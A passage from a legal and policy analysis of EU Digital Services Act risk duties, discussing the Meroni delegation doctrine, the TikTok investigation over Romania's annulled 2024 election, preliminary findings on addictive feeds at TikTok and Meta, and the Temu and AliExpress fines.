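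The court dealt briefly with bevh's complaint that Articles 34 to 37 were imprecise, answering that bevh had not shown that the imprecision stopped the articles from contributing to consumer protection. That may be right, but it would not answer the objection that imprecise duties let the wrong people decide, which Amazon did not raise.

### Who may make political choices

The argument that Amazon left out goes back to *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). An Italian steelmaker challenged payments it owed under a scheme for imported scrap metal, which the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left private bodies to run. The Court of Justice sided with the company. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks if judges can strictly check the results against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to balance competing aims, because the delegate's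 choices would then replace the institution's own.

Later cases have refined this line without abandoning it. In the *Short Selling* case of 2014, the Court of Justice let an EU agency keep its emergency powers over certain bets on falling share prices, because lawmakers had tied those powers to conditions that judges could review. Under a related rule in Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lawmakers may let the Commission supplement a law only on non-essential points. The court treats weighing conflicting interests as a political choice for the legislature. In 2012 it annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders that allowed guards to seize ships and apprehend people. It held that powers to interfere with fundamental rights on that scale required the legislature's involvement, whether or not the guards ever used them.

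The DSA and the AI Act can both be criticised for leaving political judgments to companies. Parliament and the Council listed civic discourse as something to protect but did not define it, and "society as a whole" in the AI Act is vaguer still. If false crime figures circulate on a platform, the company can remove the posts, label them, show them to fewer people, stop paying the accounts that publish them, or leave them alone and fund media literacy. Each choice reflects a view of how much falsehood a free debate should tolerate, and people disagree about that for political reasons. The law requires the measures to be proportionate to the gravity of the risk, but the company estimates that gravity itself.

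The Commission then influences the choice through guidelines, informal talks and the prospect of a fine, although it is an executive body, not the legislature. Also, once a political disagreement has become an entry in a risk assessment, anyone who wants to contest it has to argue about severity and probability scores, which favours the professionals who devised them. Lawmakers can still regulate platforms by risk, but they should settle the most contested questions themselves.

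No EU court has yet applied *Meroni* to systemic-risk duties, and the argument for doing so has a weak point. The High Authority delegated its own power, whereas a platform that ranks posts on its own service is using a freedom it would have anyway. Amazon, for example, keeps political advertising out of its shop, and no legislature voted on that. The objector can reply that a company making such a choice under threat of a fine is carrying out a public task that nobody has properly defined. This reply is less convincing if the Commission asks only for a thorough assessment, because that transfers very little public power. It is more convincing if the Commission insists on a particular remedy for poor public debate, because the case then begins to resemble *Meroni*.

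Defenders of the two laws can point to judicial review and, under the DSA, to audits. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions, and the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase its fines. Judicial review is a real safeguard when the dispute is about whether a company examined a risk at all, but a weaker one when it is about whether public debate has deteriorated, because the judge, like the company, has no objective criterion for deciding that. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its method, but not that the method rests on the right idea of civic discourse.

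The duties are therefore hard to apply to slow political change. Anyone can recognise the harm when a platform gives voters the wrong polling date. But the Commission would need a theory of democracy to show that people have become less able to steer their institutions, and it would have to pick an earlier year to which society ought to return. If it fined a company for failing to reverse the decline, the company would have an unusually strong *Meroni* argument. An order to measure the trend and publish the figures would be much safer, because it would leave the political conclusions to voters and parliaments.

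### Lawful speech

Free-expression critics, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry about how the same vagueness affects users. Parliaments decide which posts are illegal, but when a platform hides a lawful post because too many similar ones are circulating, the platform sets the limit itself, perhaps with the Commission's encouragement. Users cannot look up that limit, so some will avoid the subject altogether. A company that fears a fine for doing too little may also suppress more than it needs to. The Board acknowledged this danger when it warned against "over-moderation".

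*Amazon* offers only limited guidance because the one speech-related duty at issue was mild. Article 38 requires designated services to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The General Court of the European Union found that this interferes with Amazon's freedom of expression by restricting how it may present products. It held that the interference was justified, partly because Amazon can also keep its personalised version. But the court relied on the latitude authorities have in commercial matters, especially advertising. An order to demote lawful political posts would not be a commercial matter, so the Commission could hardly count on the same leniency.

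One way to answer the critics is to read Articles 34 and 35 narrowly, so that the Commission can require changes to a service's design but not new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. The EU courts have not ruled on this reading. It would remove the worst of the problem but not all of it, because a feed that stops promoting outrage will reduce the audience of some opinions more than others. Companies may also restrict lawful content voluntarily, and several already report doing so to reduce systemic risk.

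Platforms ranked and removed lawful posts before the DSA existed, and without it they would still do so, with no published assessment or outside auditor. The DSA also lets users contest decisions to remove or demote their posts. This is a good reply to critics who think repeal would make platforms neutral. It does not answer the worry that a government body now has a say in decisions that used to be purely private, and that a future Commission might use that power badly.

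Measures like Article 38 avoid most of this difficulty because they give people more say over what they see without requiring anyone to judge lawful opinions. But they are weak, since users have to know the option exists and choose it, and their choice changes only their own feed.

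## The Romanian presidential election of 2024 and TikTok

The Commission's clearest case about elections and civic discourse concerns Romania's 2024 presidential election, because the suspected harm involves a specific vote and a suspected cause. A little-known candidate won the first round after a surge on the video platform TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election twelve days later, and eleven days after that the Commission opened a case against TikTok. The Commission has not yet said publicly whether TikTok broke the law, and nobody has established how many votes the platform affected.

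### From the first round to the formal proceedings

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, came first with 22.94% of the vote. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) puts his support in the polls at under 1% at the start of November, 6.2% between 15 and 20 November, and 10.6% in the last days before the vote. Elena Lasconi, his opponent in the run-off planned for 8 December, finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

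National regulators can arrange a meeting with the large platforms before a vote. Slovakia, Austria and Ireland did so in 2024, but Romania asked for one only on 26 November, according to Lefterescu (2026), *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE*. The meeting took place on 29 November, and the Commission sent TikTok a formal request for information the same day. On 4 December Romania's president declassified intelligence papers on the campaign. The next day the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections and civic discourse, covering every national election in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. Such an order preserves evidence and does not imply a finding of fault.

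The Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, after a recount. On 6 December it reopened the matter on its own initiative, in light of the declassified papers, and annulled the entire election. *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's findings that the campaign had misused social media algorithms and left its advertising unlabelled, and that Georgescu's declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision extreme and deeply concerning. Nicușor Dan won the repeat election in May 2025. The annulment rested on Romanian law, so it does not show that TikTok breached the DSA.

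### What the Commission suspects

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It suspects that the company breached Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1) by failing to assess and mitigate election risks properly. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two areas of concern.

The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether TikTok managed the risk of coordinated manipulation and automated exploitation of its recommender system. This system selects videos for each user's For You feed, partly by predicting what that person will keep watching. If many accounts post, share and comment on the same material at once, the system can treat a candidate as popular and show his videos to people who have never heard of him.

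The other area is paid political content. TikTok prohibits political advertising, but a ban on buying advertisements from TikTok does little to stop someone from paying its users directly to praise a candidate. In both areas, the Commission is also asking whether TikTok took into account the regional and linguistic features of national elections. Romanian law, for instance, requires campaign material to carry an identification code, and a moderator who knew only TikTok's global rules would not think to look for it.

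A dispute over that code gives the Commission a specific case to examine. On 20 November Romania's electoral bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign posts that lacked the code. The request reached TikTok at 08:00 the next day, and almost 30 hours later TikTok confirmed that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The Romanian Intelligence Service says later checks found the posts still available there on election day. It also says TikTok classified posts from the network promoting Georgescu as entertainment and showed them without restriction, while heavily filtering his rivals' posts.

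*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) notes that TikTok's 2023 risk assessment made election misinformation a "Tier 1" priority. The dispute is therefore likely to be about how thoroughly TikTok dealt with that risk. The outside audit does not help settle this, because KPMG, TikTok's auditor, gave no opinion on the company's election measures. KPMG said it lacked documents explaining the reasons or benchmarks behind proceedings the Commission already had open against TikTok.

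### What the declassified intelligence showed

The strongest evidence in the intelligence concerns payments. TikTok confirmed to the Romanian authorities that a user called "bogpr" had paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to accounts promoting Georgescu. A South African agency also offered influencers €1,000 to distribute a video.

According to the papers, organisers used a channel on the messaging app Telegram to hand out videos, hashtags and instructions for altering clips so that TikTok would treat them as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most joined too late to affect the first round.

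The evidence on scale is weaker. The first note describes 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, but it does not explain how the service counted them. It attributes far smaller figures to TikTok, which found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the others apparently belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. The 25,000 accounts shared no internet addresses. The service took this as a sign of deliberate concealment, but unconnected supporters would also have separate addresses.

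The two notes do not establish who ran the campaign. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), a state actor "allegedly" coordinated the accounts, but the note does not name the state. It also reports TikTok's view that the participants were essentially coordinated volunteers, and says the campaign used no bot farms (large sets of automated accounts) on the platform. The service had no clear data on who carried out the more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems or what effect they had. Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024) reports that the wider set of papers described Romania as a target of Russian hybrid actions (hostile acts short of open war). This makes Russian involvement plausible but does not connect Russia to particular accounts.

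Commission officials have sometimes described the evidence more firmly than these notes justify. In October 2026 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Romanian papers showed massive disinformation campaigns amplified by bots (Dumitrescu, *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*). He may have had other documents in mind, but the second note is evidence against his description.

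### TikTok's answer

TikTok disputed the central claim, that 25,000 accounts had worked together for Georgescu. In a reply to the Commission dated 7 December 2024, it said that neither its own checks nor anything others had shown it supported this. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from the US House Judiciary Committee, published the reply. The report is partisan and treats the DSA as a censorship law, but it quotes TikTok's own submission. TikTok's head of product authenticity also told members of the European Parliament that the company had disrupted two small networks aimed at Romanians after the first round. One supported Georgescu and had 1,781 followers, according to ABC News' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*.

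TikTok's later disclosures make this answer less reassuring. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok reported in 2025 that a network of 27,217 accounts had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR through mass comments. The number is close to the intelligence figure, but the network may not be the same. Romania Insider dates the activity to December, after the first round, and buying comments in bulk is a different technique from coaching volunteers on Telegram. Still, the disclosure shows that someone could assemble a fake network of that size around this election. TikTok also reported removing six covert influence networks that targeted Romanian users in 2024.

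The US House Judiciary Committee cites press reports that another Romanian party had paid for the campaign that the intelligence services blamed on Russia. If the reports are right, the case for foreign interference is much weaker, but the DSA case changes little, because TikTok had to assess the risk of manipulation regardless of who was paying for it.

### Did TikTok change the result?

Georgescu received about 350,000 more votes than the third-placed candidate. He would have missed the run-off if about one in six of his voters had stayed at home, or if somewhat fewer had switched to his closest rivals. Nobody has shown that paid and coordinated promotion accounted for that many votes. A much smaller effect could have changed who he faced in the run-off, since only 2,740 votes separated second place from third.

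Georgescu's late rise in the polls coincided with the campaign on TikTok, which is some evidence of influence. But genuine enthusiasm would also have produced a surge of videos, and polls can miss a candidate whose supporters are hard to reach. Global Witness, a campaign group, found in an experiment that the For You feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. Albert, who reports the test, considers it unclear how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from what users chose to watch. TikTok very probably helped Georgescu, but the public evidence cannot show how much of that help was illegitimate or whether it was decisive.

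The Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, explains in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that officials can often estimate the effect of miscounted votes or missing ballots, but that the effect of campaign violations is harder to establish objectively. It therefore considers full proof of an effect too much to ask, but says a court should have genuine and objective doubts about the result before annulling it. The Commission did not examine the facts in Romania, so its report neither endorses nor condemns the annulment.

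### Where the case stands

In January 2026 the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting facts and reviewing evidence. They called its response "unacceptably slow". In October 2026 Regnier said that the investigation was continuing, and the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings or a decision since then. The DSA sets no deadline for completing an investigation.

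In the meantime, TikTok has taken steps to detect and label political accounts better, and it announced a team of 120 experts for the Romanian elections. Labelling could have an effect because TikTok limits the spread of content it recognises as political, and the intelligence service believed Georgescu had escaped those limits. But none of the reported changes alters how the For You feed ranks videos in general. Romania's regulator also brought the authorities, platforms and civil society groups together in March 2025 to test their preparations for the repeat election.

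Regnier said that every other election in Europe now contributes to the investigation, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România* quotes him as saying that the Commission does not mind who wins, though it would of course prefer a "European" party. That remark was careless for an enforcer because it gives critics an easy reason to doubt the Commission's neutrality, even if the case is only about TikTok's precautions.

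### The four questions applied to Romania

The first question, whether the law names the harm, is easy here, since Article 34 lists negative effects on electoral processes.

The case has some elements of slow harm as well as acute harm. The campaign peaked over two weeks, but according to the intelligence notes, TikTok first reported the promotion of Georgescu in 2020 and judged it suspicious in 2021. Some of his supporters' Telegram groups date from 2022. An investigation that draws on successive elections could show whether a company left the same weakness in place for years, but it would still cover public debate mainly during campaigns.

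The number of actors involved is a harder problem. The operation involved Telegram, an influencer marketplace, individual donors and TikTok's own users, and Albert cites evidence of similar coordinated campaigns on Meta's platforms. Telegram did not have the duties of a designated service at the time, so the Commission could not examine its part in the same way. The Venice Commission advises courts to assess many small irregularities together when judging whether an election was sound. A court can do this because it is judging the whole election, whereas the proceedings against TikTok concern one company's conduct.

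Article 34 requires platforms to assess risks diligently, so the Commission does not have to show how many votes TikTok changed. TikTok's internal documents and its response to the removal request are more useful to the Commission than an estimate of the effect on the election result. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to a slow decline in public debate, provided it could say what a diligent company should have noticed.

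The Romanian case was easier to investigate and remedy than a gradual loss of people's influence over their institutions would be. Investigators knew which weeks to examine and which candidate had benefited, and they had polls from before the surge. The Commission can fine TikTok, impose interim measures or accept binding commitments, but none of these could have remedied the flawed vote of 24 November. The Constitutional Court did that under national law by ordering a new election, which caused considerable political damage. No comparable procedure exists for a loss of influence spread over a decade.

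### X, Meta and public debate between elections

The Commission has also opened proceedings against X and Meta over risks to electoral processes and civic discourse, though neither case was prompted by a suspect election result. In the X case, opened in December 2023, the Commission is examining how well the platform counters information manipulation, including through Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. The fine on X in December 2025 concerned other duties.

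The Meta case, opened in April 2024, is more relevant to everyday public debate. Besides deceptive advertising and disinformation, it covers Meta's policy of recommending less political content on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission suspected that this policy breached the DSA, and said it would examine whether Meta had met its duty to assess and mitigate risks to civic discourse and elections. Such a policy affects every user's feed every day, without a foreign agent or a false statement. Its effect probably accumulates, since people see a little less about how they are governed and may not notice.

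Even so, the Commission opened the Meta case about five weeks before the European Parliament election, and the rest of the case deals largely with election risks. No proceeding seems to have concerned civic discourse alone. The Commission has acted against gradual harm in a separate TikTok case, where it preliminarily found in November 2026 that the For You feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, those findings concern mental health and body image. A feed that narrows what people see about sadness could do the same with politics, but the Commission has not made that argument.

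## Compulsive use and TikTok's recommendation feed

In February and November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not dealt properly with the way its product holds people's attention, and it made a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July. These cases come closer to addressing slow harm than the election cases do, because no single video or evening on the app causes the damage. All three findings concern physical and mental well-being, part of the fourth group of risks in Article 34, so they leave open whether the same reasoning would apply to public debate.

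### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

The February findings concern TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features constantly "reward" users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". The Commission cites research suggesting that this can lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The European Parliamentary Research Service's summary (2026) attributes the harm to prolonged, compulsive engagement that users struggle to control.

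In the Commission's view, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. One late night means little, but forty in a row are probably a sign of compulsive use, and TikTok has the records to identify such patterns. The Commission therefore faults the company for ignoring a pattern in its own data, which is easier to prove than an effect on users' health.

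The Commission considers TikTok's existing tools against overuse ineffective because users can easily dismiss the screen-time prompts and parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender system.

The July findings on Instagram and Facebook are very similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Teenagers can easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta switches on for them by default. The Commission suggests making the recommender system "less engagement-oriented"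 and disabling autoplay and infinite scroll by default, which presumably leaves users free to turn them back on.

Recital 83 of the DSA gives the Commission some support because it mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) nevertheless describes the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable and treats their strategic and symbolic side as more important. One reason for doubt is that no article of the DSA bans infinite scroll, and Article 35 leaves companies some choice among reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission can reply that it has only given examples, but that will be harder to maintain if it rejects everything else a company proposes.

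### How the For You feed narrows

The November findings deal with what the feed contains. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The algorithm counts both watching and liking a video as interaction. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, it recommends more of them, whether the person watches out of enjoyment or worry.

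A made-up example, much simpler than TikTok's real system, shows how fast such a loop can work. Suppose a feed gives each topic a share of tomorrow's videos equal to its share of today's viewing time. At first, one video in twenty is about weight loss, and the user watches each one for twice as long as any other video. The next day almost one in ten is about weight loss, and after five days more than six in ten are, though the user never asked for more of them and nobody at the company decided to show more.

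The Commission says such repetition may increase sadness or anxiety, make people unhappier with their bodies, lower their self-esteem, and worsen existing eating disorders and other mental health conditions. It is most concerned about minors and vulnerable adults.

According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They argue that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. One official said the tests did not require access to the exact algorithm. Because the officials are keeping their testing methods secret to stop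 platforms from gaming them, outsiders cannot yet judge this part of the case.

TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission says the company did not analyse them properly or put adequate safeguards in place. TikTok tries to mix other subjects into the feed, which it calls "dispersion", but the Commission found that this does not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something.

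Article 38 already requires TikTok to offer a feed without profiling, but only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to an official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) gives the number of TikTok users in the EU as 170 million. If the 0.2% figure applies to them, about 340,000 people have switched. Some of the rest may well prefer the personalised feed, but an optional alternative does little for people who use TikTok compulsively.

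The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences in its main feed, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. In the example above, removing viewing time would break the loop on the first day. It would also remove one of the signals on which TikTok's business depends, and one official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model".

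TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*. In November, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, the company said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how the platform is built, and that it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok's internal documents should resolve part of this dispute by showing how much weight a tap on "not interested" has relative to a minute of viewing, but they will not show how much harm the repetition causes.

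### Where the cases stand

All three sets of findings are still preliminary, and the companies can contest them. In a round-up on 30 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) described TikTok as preliminarily in breach, and it does not seem to have issued a final decision on addictive design or rabbit holes against either company.

| Company and subject | Commission opened proceedings | Preliminary findings |
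|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 |
| Meta, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 |
| Meta, rabbit holes | 16 May 2024 | none by July 2026 |

As Világgazdaság points out, the Commission has now accused TikTok five times of breaking the DSA but has not fined it. One of those disputes, over advertising transparency, ended with binding commitments in December 2025. The slow pace is a problem for a law about harm to young people. A child of thirteen who joined TikTok when the Commission opened its case was fifteen or sixteen by the time of the November findings.

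Officials told Martin that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes and that the Commission is "looking more widely beyond TikTok". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications of the TikTok case for other designated services with similar feeds. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, a rule that officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired. If it passes, Parliament and the Council will have made the design choice themselves, which avoids much of the *Meroni* objection.

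### Harm through repetition

A moderator who checked each video in a rabbit hole would find nothing to remove. The Commission can still bring a case because it assesses the sequence of videos, which TikTok's system produces. This also deals with one version of the problem of many actors, in which thousands of people may each have made one harmless video about what they eat and none of them is responsible for the combined effect. The Commission doesn't need to divide blame among them, because TikTok selects the videos and decides which signals to use. It also doesn't have to show that TikTok made a particular teenager ill, just as it doesn't have to count the votes that TikTok changed in Romania.

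This works because one company combines the small contributions. If a teenager sees diet videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, each company combines only its own share, and the Commission has to bring three cases. In the town council example, the residents, the planning office and the councillors each adopt a tool separately, and nobody combines the contributions.

The harm also builds up faster than the word "cumulative" suggests. An official described chains of "hundreds or even thousands of videos" of the same kind. At thirty seconds each, a thousand videos take a little over eight hours, which a heavy user could watch in a few days. Compulsive use may take months to develop, but that is still far quicker than a ten-year decline in institutions, and a yearly assessment has a fair chance of catching it. The TikTok cases are good evidence that the DSA can deal with harm made up of many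 small parts, but weaker evidence that it can deal with harm that takes a generation to develop.

### From mental health to public debate

Article 34 refers to "the person's" physical and mental well-being, so the harm is to individuals, even when millions are affected. Psychologists can measure this harm with standard questionnaires for anxiety and body dissatisfaction, doctors can diagnose eating disorders, and both can assess the same person over time. Almost everyone agrees that fewer eating disorders would be better.

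Világgazdaság reports that a Commission official, asked how the rabbit-hole effect might contribute to radicalisation, said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. This suggests that the Commission left politics out for practical reasons, not because it considered political effects outside the law. The text supports treating them as covered, since Article 34 arguably sets a lower threshold for civic discourse than for well-being.

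The Commission would mainly need different evidence. It could probably reuse the first half of its method by collecting lawful political videos and recording how quickly a feed narrows to one subject or point of view. For the second half, it relied on psychologists and psychiatrists, who could connect repetition with harm. It would now need political scientists, who disagree about how much a feed changes what people believe. A useful study would compare users of narrow and more varied feeds over a year or more, measuring what each group knows about recent public decisions and whether they have come across arguments against their own views.

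Platforms can run such comparisons. Martin mentions an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Withholding a safety measure from teenagers is very hard to defend. Comparing two ordinary ways of ranking political videos would be much easier to justify, and the Commission would learn more from the results than from another review of company documents.

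Even with good data, assessing the effects would require more than adding up changes in users' well-being. A person whose feed has gradually dropped all politics may feel better. A survey of users' well-being would then record an improvement, even though fewer people in her town now know what the council is doing. That loss, if it is one, affects everyone the council governs, including people who have never used TikTok.

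The best argument for extending the reasoning to political content is that the feedback loop works the same way whatever the subject. If viewing time drives the feed, people who linger on videos that make them angry about politicians will get more such videos, just as people who linger on diet videos get more of those. It would be odd to require a company to study how repetition affects its users' body image but not their knowledge of public affairs.

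The best argument against it is that health provides a standard that politics lacks. Someone who watches diet videos at two in the morning often wishes she had stopped, so the Commission can judge the feed by her own wishes and ask TikTok to give them more weight. But a committed voter may sincerely say she wants to see only her own party's videos, and a feed that followed her stated preferences might narrow faster than one that relied on viewing time. To call this harmful, the Commission would have to decide how much of the other side's content she ought to see.

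Like the *Meroni* objection, this argument is much stronger against remedies than against risk assessment. The Commission can ask whether TikTok ever checked how its feed changes the political information users receive, without deciding what mix they should receive.

Neither argument extends the law to a gradual loss of human control. The February and July findings rest on the idea that people use a service more than they would want to on reflection. The councillors who read summaries instead of letters have no such regret. They chose the tool because it saves time and would probably choose it again.

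## The evidence behind the Temu, AliExpress and X fines

The findings against TikTok and Meta on compulsive use are still provisional, so they show little about what the Commission needs for a final decision. Its fines on two online marketplaces show more. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for assessing its risks badly, and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for both assessing and mitigating its risks badly. The Commission did not have to prove in either case that a product had hurt anyone, which is encouraging for those who want the law to cover diffuse harm. But both cases were about illegal goods, which investigators can buy, test and count. A third fine, of €120 million on X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency rules. It is relevant here because it partly concerned researchers' access to data, without which outsiders can rarely show a slow change.

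### Temu

The Commission opened proceedings against Temu in October 2024 and announced the fine on 28 May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the company's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal items. It also failed to properly assess how its recommender systems and paid influencers could spread those items further.

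The Commission used mystery shopping to check how common illegal items were, with an independent testing organisation posing as a customer. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

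These results do not show what share of Temu's products is illegal. The Commission announced no percentages or sample sizes, the testers presumably chose chargers and baby toys because they are often dangerous, and customs officers tend to open parcels that look suspicious. But the Commission needed to show only that Temu's estimate was far too low and that the company had not looked for better evidence.

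Some of that evidence came from consumer groups. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that BEUC, the consumer organisation that supported the Commission in *Amazon*, found toys on Temu with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. BEUC published those tests in February 2025, too late for the 2024 assessment, but it had already complained about Temu in May 2024.

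The Commission based the fine on the nature and duration of the breach and the number of EU users affected, and named no mitigating factor. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment under the DSA and did not reflect its current systems. Although a first assessment under a new law may deserve some leniency, that is a weak excuse for relying on sector-wide information, because Article 34 expressly requires an assessment specific to the service.

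On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's action plan. As The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* describes it, Temu will:

- carry out a risk analysis tailored to its platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods;
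- look at how sellers deliberately use its features to promote such goods.

All five measures involve gathering information, which fits a breach of the duty to assess risks. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. Six months may be long enough to show whether fewer dangerous chargers are on sale, but not to show slower changes.

### AliExpress

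AliExpress, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, had 193 million European users in 2025 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). The Commission opened its case in March 2024. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments that settled most of its concerns, and on the same day issued preliminary findings on illegal products. It fined AliExpress on 20 July 2026, in what was the largest fine under the DSA up to then.

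The Commission first criticised how AliExpress had assessed its moderation. According to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026), the company overestimated its detection systems and did not realistically compare the number of moderators with the number of listings they had to check. If 100 moderators can each check 500 listings a day and sellers post 200,000 that need checking, three-quarters go unchecked, whatever the written policy. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that "Scale is not an excuse". The law firm writing on Mondaq says the case makes staffing a legal question as well as a business decision.

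The Commission also found in its own tests that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before effectively removing them. AliExpress's risk assessment had not dealt adequately with this.

The company's assessment used only one quantitative indicator, which did not properly measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing in a similar form. The Commission did not say publicly what the indicator was, but a hypothetical example shows the problem. Suppose sellers post 1,000 listings for unsafe chargers, shoppers report all of them, and the marketplace removes 950, a removal rate of 95%. If the sellers repost 900 the next day with new photographs, the removal rate is still 95%, but 950 unsafe listings are on sale.

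Assessments of risks to public debate can have the same weakness. A platform may remove more fake accounts every year while the number still active also grows. After the AliExpress decision, the Commission can argue that a platform breaches its duty to assess risks if it relies on the number of removals, at least where a better measure is available.

CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* describes mitigation controls that did not work in practice. Illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them. Shops it had penalised kept trading. Sellers put products in the wrong category to face more lenient checks, and AliExpress had too few staff to catch them. A mandatory "brand authorisation" system, meant to keep out counterfeits, was also understaffed and easy to get around.

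The Commission treated the DSA's novelty as a mitigating factor when it set AliExpress's fine. The Mondaq article lists a second mitigating factor, that the breaches ran only until June 2025. This seems to be a misreading, because the Commission said the breaches lasted "at least" until then and used the date to measure their duration. The novelty argument would be stronger for a company accused of ignoring a gradual loss of human control, because no other company would have assessed that risk either.

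AliExpress called the decision disproportionate, and *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that the company said it planned to appeal. Its action plan was due on 20 October 2026. If it met that deadline, the Board had a month to give an opinion and the Commission has a further month, until about 20 December, to decide. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

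### Failing to assess and causing harm

The Commission showed that Temu's risk assessment was poor and that shoppers were very likely to encounter illegal products. It did not have to show that those products had caused harm, such as a charger starting a fire or a toy choking a child. Article 34's wording already suggested that proof of harm was not required, and the Temu decision applies that reading, since the whole fine is for failing to assess risk properly.

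This helps with diffuse risks, such as a slight loss of political news on each of ten platforms. A company accused of causing harm can reasonably answer that others contributed too, but that does not excuse it for failing to examine its own contribution.

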